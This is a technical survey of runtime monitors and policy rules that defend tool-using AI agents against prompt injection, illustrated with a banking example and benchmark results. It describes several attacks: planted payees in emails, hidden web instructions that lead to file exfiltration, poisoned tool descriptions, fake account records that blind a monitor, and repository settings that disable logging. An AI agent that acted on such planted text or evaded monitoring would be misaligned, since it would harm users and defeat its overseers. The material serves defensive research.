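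The active skill is not always the one behind an action, since a file from an earlier session may still steer the agent. In their defence SkillRelayGuard, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, therefore require three pieces of evidence before linking a file to a skill:

- an instruction or requirement in the skill
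- a tool record showing that the agent carried it out
- matching content in the file

If a skill asks for a handover note, the trace contains the write, and the note appears in the file, then the link holds. A changed file alone does not establish the link. A separate language model proposes the links when the session ends, and ordinary software checks that the cited evidence exists. Later sessions can use the resulting record, but it comes too late to help judge the session that produced the file.

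A trace needs an explicit link from each sub-agent to the parent's call that started it, because timing and process numbers are poor substitutes. Claude Code records this link by nesting the sub-agent's calls under that parent call. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a sub-agent may share an operating-system process with its parent, and that two agents may run commands through the same program. Matching actions by time could then attribute one agent's actions to the other. ExecWeave links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate, and otherwise leaves the link blank. That candidate can still be wrong if the collector missed the real process.

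### Tracing in the application and in the operating system

Application-level tracing records events from inside the agent's own software. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that wraps an agent's methods without changing its code. The package writes one event when a method starts and another when it finishes or fails. It records method calls, exchanges with the language model (including any reasoning the model returns), and contact with outside systems such as databases. All events share a format that includes a timestamp and identifiers linking each step to the larger task.

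This kind of trace can include the payee of a `send_money` call and the result that supplied the account number. But if the agent runs a script, the log may show only the call that started the script. AgentTrace also lets the agent continue when logging fails. That is sensible for debugging, but a monitor that guards payments should hold any call it cannot record.

Operating-system tracing also records the script's processes, files and network connections, but by itself it doesn't show the reason for each action. A network connection could result from the user's request, a planted instruction or an unrelated program.

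*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two views without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentSight reads the agent's exchanges with the language model where the software encrypts or decrypts them, and it records system events from the agent's process and its descendants. It then connects a model response to later events by checking which process started which, whether the event followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names, addresses or commands match.

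In one test of AgentSight, a web page with a hidden instruction led a programming agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, covering the sequence from the page to the transfer, and a second language model flagged the sequence as an attack. Across three programming tasks, AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9%. The detection result comes from a single case and does not establish a false alarm rate.

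Delayed effects are harder to connect to their cause. Suppose an agent schedules a script and the system runs it an hour later. The script is not a descendant of the agent's process, and it starts long after the time window has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label for the original model exchange to every file and connection the agent touches. A process that later opens the file picks up the label. In their test, the label linked a scheduled script's network connection to the exchange that had created the script. Running time rose by 4.5% to 8.0%. Labels can also spread too far, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels connect unrelated events or miss real links.

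These low overheads depend on how the trace is collected. ExecWeave's portable collector checks the system at intervals instead of receiving each event from the kernel. It can miss short-lived processes, and it increased the median running time by 62% to 409% in three test workloads.

An application-level trace with full arguments is probably enough for an agent that can act only through a few known tools, but an agent with a shell needs operating-system tracing too.

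### Protecting the log and its contents

An agent that can write to its own log can remove the evidence a monitor needs. Liao and colleagues keep their records outside the folders the agent can change. They also keep a hash of each file (a short code computed from its contents), which ties the record to one version of the file. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks links between processes and files in the kernel, outside the application's control.

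The settings that govern logging need the same protection. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the address that receives the logs, and files in a code repository cannot redirect them. A repository's settings can still turn off a type of log unless the administrator has fixed that option too. Programming agents can often edit the repository, so an agent could use this option to turn off logs for a later session.

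A complete trace is also a privacy risk. The account number that exposes the planted payee is personal or commercial information, and so is much of the email around it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, an attribute list from an open standard for logs and traces, warns that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's related *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still in development, make recording the chat history optional. *Gen AI* includes identifiers for agents, conversations and tool calls, but none for skills, approvals or trust domains.

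Claude Code leaves prompts and tool arguments out of its exported log by default. Even with detailed logging on, its tool events truncate argument values longer than 512 characters, so a recipient near the end of a long argument may be missing. A monitor that relies on this log would lack the evidence for some of its decisions.

One compromise is to let the monitor read complete arguments during the run but store sensitive values only as keyed hashes, which are codes computed with a secret key. The same account number always gives the same code, so a reviewer can still check whether a payee appeared in the transaction history. The operator has to standardise the numbers first, because an extra space would change the code. A reviewer who needs to know whom the agent paid must look up the payment at the bank.

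## Rules over the order and origin of tool calls

A monitor needs rules to turn a trace into verdicts. The simplest rules depend only on the pending call. Stronger ones also depend on which calls came earlier, what values they returned and how long ago they ran.

Metric first-order temporal logic can express all of these. Its formulas can refer to the order of events ("temporal"), to particular values such as an account number ("first-order"), and to the amount of time between events ("metric"). Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules in this logic and checked finished logs against them with MonPoly, an existing program that reads a formula and a log and reports every point where the log breaks the formula. *Maris* (2025) had already used MonPoly inside a running multi-agent system to check actions before they took effect, in that case against privacy rules.

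In the formulas below, □ means "at every point in the run", ∀p means "for every p", → means "if … then", and ONCE means "now or at some earlier point".

### Four kinds of rule

A per-call rule depends only on the call that the agent is about to make. This one caps the size of a transfer:

□ ∀p ∀m. (transfer(p, m) → m ≤ 1000)

The formula means that whenever the agent transfers an amount m to a payee p, m is at most 1,000. The monitor needs no memory to check this.

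Per-call rules can also search a call's arguments for dangerous content. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe a firewall that checks the text of each call for 22 patterns, such as signs of a tampered database query. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had put together and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries that contained an "or" condition. The attacks used known techniques, so the perfect score is little evidence that the firewall would block new ones. In the payment example, this kind of check would find almost nothing suspicious, because the fraudulent transfer contains only an ordinary account number and amount.

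A precedence rule requires one event to come before another. The first of Kekatos and colleagues' five generic rules is of this kind:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a))

Under the formula, someone must approve each destructive action before the agent takes it. The other four rules have the same form and cover the other classes of risky action. The replay applied the rules more loosely, accepting any earlier approval in the same run, so permission to delete a draft would also have covered deleting a database.

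A value-bound rule closes that gap by using the same value on both sides:

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ONCE known(p))

At every point in the run, the agent may transfer money to a payee only if that specific payee is already known, so one known payee does not justify a payment to another.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's customer-service agent that must identify the customer before it opens an order. If a rule checked only the sequence of calls, a customer could give their own email address and then ask about anyone's order. Agent-C, the paper's system, therefore also requires the customer number from the identity lookup to match the order's owner. The trace may not contain the owner, so the monitor reads it from the shop's database.

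The fourth kind of rule adds a time window:

□ ∀o. (export(o) → ONCE[0,24] consent(o))

In words, whenever the agent exports an object, someone must have consented to that export within the past 24 hours. In Kekatos and colleagues' test log, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and accepted another after someone renewed the consent. A related formula counts events and flags the third use of a device within six hours. Kekatos and colleagues wrote these logs themselves because the benchmarks contain no timestamps. The tests show that the formulas behave as intended, but not how often they would catch anything in practice.

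A window can also be measured in steps. In one of Ferrando's experiments, an agent may repair a system only if an approval came within the last six steps and a backup point within the last three. Step counts are easy to distort. If the software drops events it treats as irrelevant before they reach the monitor, an old approval will look more recent than it is.

A rule that requires the agent to do something later, such as close every file it opens, is a liveness property, so a monitor can't report a violation partway through a run. Agent-C therefore checks such rules again when the agent tries to finish. *MENTOR* (2026) treats finishing as a tool call named `done` and blocks it while required steps are missing. This turns the requirement into a precedence rule that a monitor can enforce, because the agent must close every file it opened before it can call `done`.

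### The banking example in full

Suppose the supplier's account ends in 7731, the planted account ends in 9064, and both transfers are for 480. The monitor adds a payee to its known list only if that payee appears in the bank's transaction history.

| Call | Honest run | Attacked run | Known payees after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Returns the supplier's invoice | Returns a request to pay "the March difference" to 9064 | None |
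| `get_transactions` | Returns past payments to 7731 | Returns past payments to 7731 | 7731 |
| `send_money` | Proposes 480 to 7731 | Proposes 480 to 9064 | 7731 |

When the agent proposes the transfer, the monitor's known list is the same in both runs. Only the payee of the pending call differs. Here is how five possible rules would judge the two transfers:

| Rule | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
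| No transfer above 1,000 | Allow | Allow |
| An approval before any transfer | Flag | Flag |
| An account lookup before any transfer | Allow | Allow |
| An account lookup in the hour before any transfer | Allow | Allow |
| The payee must come from an account lookup | Allow | Flag |

A stricter approval rule or a shorter time window would not help, because neither rule refers to the payee. The last rule does, and it separates the runs without anyone having to judge whether the email sounds suspicious.

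The rule ignores the amount, so a payment to a known supplier would pass even if an email had inflated the bill. A legitimate first payment to a new supplier would not pass unless a further rule accepted an approval for that particular payee. Kekatos and colleagues also counted anyone who had sent money to the account as a known payee, which is probably looser than most operators would want.

A monitor can also trace everything that might have influenced a call, rather than one exact value as the rule above does. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that stores the run as a graph in which each event points to later events that may depend on it. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted input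 and sensitive data appear anywhere in the email's history. The rule still applies if the agent paraphrases the sensitive data, which a search for the exact text would miss.

FORGE's drawback is that it treats every message from the model as dependent on everything the model has read. Both transfers in the banking example come after an outside email, so a rule against payments influenced by outside email would also block the legitimate one. On AgentDojo, FORGE's rules reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The agent's prompt repeated the user's request both with and without the rules, so the difference comes from the rules.

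### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs, without running an agent. They took 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs. They also used all 483 chains from STAC.

At least one of the five generic rules fired on 1,354 of the successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%), 347 of the STAC chains (71.8%) and 36 of the benign runs (29.3%). The benign rate is imprecise because there were so few benign runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Kekatos and colleagues repeated the STAC check with three other monitors, one of which has a mathematically verified core. All four flagged the same 347 chains, so the misses are unlikely to be due to a bug in one monitor. The missed chains typically ended in an action outside the five classes, such as a change to a calendar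 or a spam filter.

The rates varied a great deal between AgentDojo's four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |

The problem is clearest in the banking row, where the rules caught nearly every attack but also fired on about four in five honest runs. That is far too many for a monitor that blocks calls.

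The cause is visible in the formula. A run breaks the first generic rule when

destructive(a) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(a)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so ONCE approved(a) is always false and ¬ONCE approved(a) is always true. That leaves only destructive(a). The rule was supposed to depend on the run's history, but on this data it merely recognizes a type of action. As Kekatos and colleagues point out, a list of risky keywords would give the same verdicts. Honest banking tasks move money too, so a rule that recognizes payments can't separate them from attacks.

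This is a fault in the data more than in the logic, but it means nobody has yet shown how well the generic rules perform when approvals are present. τ-bench conversations include approvals but no labelled attacks, so testing on it wouldn't show this either.

The value-bound rule could use information that the traces did contain. Binding the payment rule to the payee reduced benign firing on the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email, which accepts only recipients from the user's contacts or calendar, reduced benign firing on the workspace tasks from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

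The drop in benign firing on the banking tasks amounts to only five runs, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs from all the recorded models and defences. The bound rule removed 75 false alarms and added none (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³). This p-value is less impressive than it looks, because the bound rule is the generic rule with an extra condition and could never have added a false alarm. The size of the reduction matters more. Across 22 models without defences, the median reduction was 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. The headline result is therefore better than an operator should expect from a typical model in that set.

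The gain is also smaller when all five rules run together, because an honest run that no longer triggers the payment rule may still trigger another. With both bound rules in the full set, the share of honest runs flagged across the four groups of tasks fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%.

These figures don't measure how much harm was prevented or how many tasks failed. A rule that fires in a replay would have paused a live agent, but the agent might then have found another route, or the user might have approved the call within seconds.

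### Protecting the monitor's own history

A rule about known payees depends on an accurate list of them. That list comes from the trace, which includes some text that outsiders can write. If the monitor's software wrongly parses planted text as an account record, it adds the planted payee to the list, and the rule does not flag payments to that payee.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this on 403 successful banking attacks that the payee rule had flagged. Planting one line that resembled an account record stopped the rule from flagging 94.0% of them. In the same test of the email rule, 99.0% of 203 previously flagged attacks went unflagged. Mentioning the payee in an ordinary sentence had no effect. This attack targets only the monitor, so a model that better resists planted instructions would not help.

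An obvious repair is to trust only tool results, but emails and web pages also reach the agent as tool results. The email rule already had this restriction when the planted text defeated it. Kekatos and colleagues instead use what they call call–answer binding, which trusts a value only if it answers a lookup that the agent issued. In slightly adapted notation:

known(p) ↔ ∃t. ONCE (lookup(t) ∧ NEXT result(t, p))

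Here ↔ means "exactly when", ∃t means "for some t", and NEXT means "at the next event". A payee p is therefore known exactly when the agent earlier issued a lookup t and the next event was the result of t, containing p. Planted text that only looks like a result is not the result of any lookup, so it adds no payees to the list.

With this definition, the planted text no longer suppressed either rule in any run. The payee rule still flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks and 6 of 25 benign runs, and the email rule's figures didn't change either.

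In the banking example, the agent also issues `read_inbox`, so the planted email does answer a call. The repair therefore works only if the operator counts `get_transactions` as a lookup but not `read_inbox`. Even a trusted lookup can return text from outsiders, such as the message attached to a bank transfer, so the monitor should take payees only from the account number field. If an agent runs several lookups at once, the event after a call may belong to a different lookup, so the harness should match each result to its call by an identifier.

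Kekatos and colleagues tested one family of attacks. The repair offers no protection if an attacker can fake a matching lookup or has taken over the tool that answers it. They also propose three conditions that they could not test, because the benchmarks lack the necessary fields:

- A trusted contact must date from before the session.
- An approval must cover the exact payee and amount.
- A new payee must have the user's explicit confirmation.

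The original and repaired rules gave identical results on runs without planted text. An operator who tests only on ordinary traffic, or on attacks designed without the monitor in mind, would therefore have no reason to choose the safer, repaired rules.

### Who writes and maintains the rules

Temporal logic is compact, but few people who run agents can write it. Other rule languages are easier to use and usually express less.

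In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's bank-transfer example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The rule takes a few short lines, but someone has to program the condition as a function, which needs an up-to-date list of family members. Such a function can read the whole run so far, so AgentSpec can express rules about history. But the history check is then custom code, which a reviewer has to read to learn what the rule does.

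A few rules can cover many cases. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules by hand for 750 risky programming requests. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a small sample of the requests, and these caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules failed because they were too narrow, such as one that protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. A rule for household robots was too broad and banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

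*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules have no operators for order or time. Instead, a language model writes a new policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. In one example, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy then permits Slack messages only to that name. This has much the same effect as a value-bound rule.

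Because the model that writes the policy updates reads untrusted text, Progent checks each update with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of constraints implies another. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Any other update needs approval, as only 6% of updates did on AgentDojo.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, however, the approver accepted every update, so the solver's check prevented nothing and the result reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero.

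The solver guarantees only that permissions do not grow without approval. If the first policy allows payments to anyone, an update that allows payments only to the wrong account narrows the permissions, so it takes effect without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes more broadly that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

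| Rule language | What a rule can depend on | Who writes it | Main upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The pending call, and the history if the author programs it | An operator, or a model that drafts rules for review | The code and lists behind each condition |
| Progent | The tool and its arguments, under a policy that changes during the run | A model for each task, and an operator for permanent rules | Reviewing updates that add permissions |
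| Agent-C | Order, arguments, results and stored data | A developer, possibly with a model's help | Functions that read each tool's stored data |
| FORGE | Anything that may have influenced the call | An operator, possibly with a model's help | Labels for untrusted and sensitive sources |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | Order, values and elapsed time | A specialist | The mapping from tool names to action classes |

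Kamath and colleagues compared their own Agent-C with AgentSpec on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Open-weight models followed the shop's and airline's policies 37.79% of the time without a guardrail, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's design should produce a perfect score, because its solver rejects every call that would break a rule. The completion rates are more informative, because they show that strict rules did not make the agents less useful. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of tasks within the policy, up from 71.8%, and GPT-5 completed 70.6%, up from 66.1%.

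All these guarantees apply to the formal rule, which may differ from the intended policy. For example, one of τ-bench's policies allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool may well check this itself.

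Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in a policy has a rule in the translation, and that every rule comes from a requirement. The refund formula would probably pass the first check, since a rule for refunds exists. A person still needs to test whether the rule blocks cases that the policy forbids. *AgentLTL* avoids the translation step by having developers write rules directly in terms of the tools and their arguments. This removes one source of error, though developers can still misread the policy.

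### When one formalism is not enough

Rules about order or origin can't detect harm that lies in the wording of a message. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their generic rules on R-Judge, where many unsafe records involve private information or bad advice. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

Ferrando tested two monitors together on a simulated agent that repairs computer systems and then sends a report. The first, a temporal monitor, required a recent approval and a recent backup point before a repair. It also blocked reports that another component had labelled secret, but never received their text. The second monitor checked each report's text and destination, without access to the history. The test had 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe.

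| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The temporal monitor let through a report to a forbidden address and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor let through a repair without approval and another whose approval was too old. Ferrando constructed these cases to need both monitors, so the table shows that the combination works but not how accurate it would be on real traffic.

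To combine such different monitors, Ferrando's system converts events from all sources into a common format. It then sends each monitor only the fields it needs, and translates each monitor's output into one of four verdicts: permit, reject, inconclusive or error. In this test, one rejection was enough to block a call. An operator can replace a monitor with one written in another rule language without changing the rest of the system, if the new monitor gives the same verdicts and responds in time.

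The fields a monitor receives limit what it can do. Ferrando proves that if a monitor receives the same data for two histories that need different verdicts, no rule based on that data can be right about both. This is true of the two banking runs when the monitor receives only tool names. In another of Ferrando's tests, the agent had approval to report on one incident and tried to report on a different one. The monitors blocked the report only when the events included an incident number.

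A monitor also has to treat a blocked attempt differently from a completed action. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to request an unapproved repair. After one such request, the rule stays broken for the rest of the run, so a monitor that blocks calls whenever a rule is broken will reject all later calls, including safe ones. Ferrando's temporal monitor instead checks whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened. The agent can then get approval and try again, and the first attempt stays in the log.

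*MENTOR* combines temporal logic for the order of calls with a solver for their arguments, and builds the rules for both once from a manual. But some of the information these rules need is in prose, such as the user's request or the text of a tool result. A language model labels this text during the run, and the formal rules rely on its labels. If planted text causes the model to assign a false label, the rules will give the wrong verdict, just as the payee rule did when the account record was false.

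## Checking transitions against the task and across skills

A standing rule applies to every run and does not refer to the user's request. "Pay only known payees", for example, would let an agent pay the same supplier twice when the user asked for one payment. Progent writes a policy for each task, but it also revises the policy based on tool results, which outsiders can influence. Stricter designs take permissions only from the user's request and other trusted sources, and limit what the agent's later reading can change.

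How well this works depends on how much the request specifies. *Trident* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of request. A user who asks the agent to email Jane about a 15-minute delay has specified every action. A user who asks for help with the pending tasks in Jane's email about a buffet has specified the sender and the subject, but the actions depend on the email's contents. A user who asks the agent to do what Jane's email says has specified almost nothing, and no policy can always separate what this user wants from what an attacker wrote in the email.

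### Trident's loop, step by step

Trident is built for the middle kind of request. In its main example, a manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to follow the email's instructions, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. The email contains an invoice and two planted lines. One gives new bank details, and the other asks for the attendee list to be sent to an outside address.

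The system divides the agent's work between three language models. A planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text. A data model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. A policy model writes the permissions and receives only trusted inputs. Ordinary software, called the reference monitor, checks everything the three models produce. A run goes as follows:

1. **Write the policy.** Before the agent opens the email, the policy model reads the user's request, the tool definitions and a root policy that an administrator wrote in advance. It writes a ceiling for the task, which here allows one payment to a vendor on file and messages to Jane and one vendor contact. It also writes a narrower starting policy, which allows reading the email and replying to Jane but no payment yet. Finally, it selects rules with a blank in them from the administrator's library, such as "one payment of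 at most $5,000 to the account in a vendor record".
2. **Check the policy.** The monitor verifies that the starting policy fits inside the ceiling and the ceiling inside the root policy. Every permitted way of filling the blanks must fit inside the ceiling too. If a check fails, the policy model gets a counterexample and a limited number of further attempts.
3. **Propose an action.** The planner proposes a question for the data model, a tool call or a final answer. It sees the email only as a sealed reference, without the text.
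4. **Reserve the reply.** Even a bare "OK" or "FAIL" can carry information from an attacker to the planner. The monitor sets aside an allowance for the reply, and does not run the action if too little is left.
5. **Answer questions.** If the planner asked a question, the data model answers in a fixed format. The planner sees answers from a short list of allowed values, such as yes or no. Free text stays sealed, though a tool call can still use it, for example as the body of an email.
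6. **Check tool calls.** The monitor refuses any call that breaks the root policy. It runs a call that also satisfies the ceiling and the current task policy. If a call satisfies only the root policy, the user sees the exact call and decides, unless all its inputs are trusted, in which case the monitor approves it.
7. **Repeat.** The planner receives the reply and proposes its next action, up to a limit on the number of steps.

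In the example, the agent looks up the caterer in the vendor records. The monitor copies the account number from that record into the payment rule, which now permits one payment to that account. The updated rule has the same effect as a value-bound rule but exists only for this task. The planted account number comes from the email, so a payment to it breaks the root policy. A message to the outside address also breaks the policy.

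The monitor also measures and limits how much information the planner receives from untrusted text, counted in bits rather than tokens or money. An answer with k allowed values counts as log₂ k bits. Whether the email contains an invoice is 1 bit, and which of three vendors sent it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The two answers have 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations, so the planted text can at most determine which of the six the planner reads, and none of them includes an account number.

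If β is the limit on answers and σ is the limit on "OK" and "FAIL" replies, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions. This guarantee assumes that the user's decisions, the trusted inputs and the models' randomness are fixed. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof.

The bound is weak at realistic settings. On the harder of Trident's two benchmarks, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for replies, depending on the model. Even limits of 19 and 5 bits, the low ends of those ranges, would allow 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. A single bit is enough to select a harmful action if the policy permits it. The limits in the experiments were too high to take effect, so the results below come from the sealed text, the policy and the user's review.

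### What Trident's tests found

An agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks without reading the untrusted content, so Trident's developers wrote a second benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on the text that contains the attack. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 12.9% to 68.1% of runs, depending on the model. With Trident and a user who approved every request, they succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8%. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call.

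Real users will fall somewhere between those two. Trident issued about one approval request per attacked run, and more than 90% of these requests did not show the attacker's call. People who mostly see legitimate requests may stop reading them closely.

Trident's policy suited these tasks much better than two alternatives did. CaMeL, a defence that writes its whole plan before reading any data, let no attack through, but with GPT-4.1 it completed only 7.4% of the tasks even without attacks. Progent completed far more, but attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs when the user approved every policy update, because the model that writes the updates reads the attacker's text.

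With GPT-4.1 and no attack, Trident still completed only 60.7% of ReplanInject tasks, against about 86% for the undefended agent. It did worst on 18 tasks where the content decides which actions to take, completing 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. In 27 of 48 reviewed failures, the planner had picked the wrong record, value or tool, and only one failure involved a need for text that Trident had sealed. Stronger models would probably recover some of the loss. The test excluded the latest models because they resist most of these attacks unaided. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a defence resisted every attack on AgentDojo.

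Three of the 45 tasks asked the agent to do what an email said. In those tasks, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything. The user's request leaves the decision to the email, so it contains little information from which to derive a policy.

### Narrowing authority at each step

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text and restricts only what the agent may do as a result. Its monitor translates each proposed call into a capability (such as reading or executing), a target, an expected effect and the resource that prompted the call. It then looks for a grant of authority that covers the call. Each grant records who issued it, which agent or session holds it, which targets and capabilities it covers, and when it expires. A grant can come only from the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent, so a web page that labels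 an address as an "audit endpoint" does not authorize any call.

The task sets the widest authority, and each step receives the same or less. If A is the set of permitted actions, then A(step) ⊆ A(task). An agent allowed to read a folder and write a report might have only read permission while it collects material. Nothing it finds in the folder can add permission to send email.

AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive calls. A high estimate can change an "allow" into a question to the user, a sandboxed run or a block, but a low estimate can never authorize a call that no grant covers. The monitor also keeps a history and looks for risky sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting the network.

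On AgentTrap, the benchmark of malicious skills, AIRGuard reduced successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33 of 91 to 5. It reduced usefulness less there than on DTAP-150, a set of tasks in programming, file management, finance, law and telecoms, where completion of benign tasks fell by 11 to 18 percentage points across four models. The usefulness results come from 50 benign tasks per benchmark.

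In one AgentTrap case, AIRGuard blocked an attack but also kept the agent from finishing the user's task. The user wanted a presentation updated, and the skill's helper script would have inserted a hidden note. AIRGuard had granted permission to read, write and respond but not to execute, so the script never ran, and the agent reported that it could not complete the task.

Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini without enforcing it outside the model. Attack success on DTAP-150 fell from 22% to 17%, and benign completion stayed at 86%. With the full monitor, attack success fell to 4% and benign completion to 75%. Enforcing the policy outside the model therefore accounted for most of the protection and all of the drop in benign completion.

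### Replanning with suspect tools isolated

The text that misleads an agent is sometimes in the tool list. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoned tool descriptions. In its example, the description of an account-backup tool includes an instruction to email the account details to an outsider before transferring money. The agent may follow this instruction without calling the backup tool. The trace then contains an unexplained move to the email tool, and blocking that tool would also stop legitimate email.

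Their defence, Tool-Guard, separates the email tool from whatever may be influencing it. It works in four stages:

1. The planner proposes a next call from the full list of tools.
2. One check asks whether the call fits the user's request and the calls already accepted. Another asks whether its arguments come from the request or earlier results. A language model makes both judgements, without access to the tool descriptions.
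3. If either check fails, Tool-Guard moves the proposed tool to a separate list. The planner then plans twice, each time with only one list's descriptions. The email tool is now considered without the backup tool's description.
4. Tool-Guard picks one of the resulting proposals and checks it in the same way. It allows at most three attempts at the same call.

A tool that is moved is not necessarily malicious, and the agent can still use it. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Tool-Guard completed 72.2% of benign tasks, while a version that kept the checks but did not separate the tools completed 55.7%. Both had an attack success rate of 2.1%. The checks stop the attacks, and separating the tools lets the agent find another way to continue.

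An attacker who knew Tool-Guard's design and repeatedly rewrote the poisoned description raised attack success on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 2.06%, or two of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The models in these tests are old, and both checks depend on a language model's judgement, so the result is weak evidence of how current agents would fare.

The table compares the three defences. Trident's attack figures assume the user approves every request. A dash means the work gives no figure.

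| Defence, test and model | Attack success, without and with | Benign tasks completed, without and with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident, AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 34.1% and 0.1% | 82.5% and 68.0% | $0.119 per run, up from $0.012 |
| Trident, ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | 68.1% and 4.1% | about 86% and 60.7% | 3.8 times Progent's cost |
| AIRGuard, AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% and 5.5% | 88.0% and 84.0% | – |
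| AIRGuard, DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% and 1.0% | 90.0% and 72.0% | – |
| Tool-Guard, AgentDojo with poisoned descriptions, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% and 0.8% | – and 65.7% | 1.45 times the tokens, 3.7 times the running time |

The attacks differ from row to row, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. It does show that overhead depends on the measure, since Tool-Guard increases token use by less than 50% but nearly quadruples the waiting time.

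### Why a finished step does not permit the next one

A monitor that judges each step alone can miss harm spread across several skills. Each step can look reasonable, and the skills pass information to each other through files the agent wrote.

In the earlier example of the deleted source file, the agent relied on its own status file, which recorded that the summary was finished and the source was ready for cleanup. The summary was finished, but the agent could have written the same status file whether the user had permitted or forbidden the deletion.

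Dong and colleagues turn this point into a bound. Let V be everything the agent consults at the handoff, namely the status file and the context around it, but not the part of the original request that settles the matter. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of V when the user permits the action, and P₋ its distribution when the user forbids it. Any rule that decides from V alone satisfies

false allows + false denials ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

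False allows are the share of forbidden cases where the rule allows the action, and false denials are the share of permitted cases where the rule denies it. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of views. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose the file says "ready for cleanup" in 90% of the runs where the user permits deletion and in 80% of the runs where the user forbids it. Otherwise it says "not ready". The distance is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Four possible rules give these results:

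| Rule | False allows | False denials | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete if the file says "ready" | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Delete half the time if the file says "ready" | 40% | 55% | 95% |
| Always delete | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Never delete | 0% | 100% | 100% |

No method of interpreting the file can bring the sum below 90%. If an attacker's skill makes the agent write "ready" every time, the distance falls to zero and the sum rises to 100%. Copying the file or verifying that nobody has changed it does not help, because neither adds information about what the user permitted.

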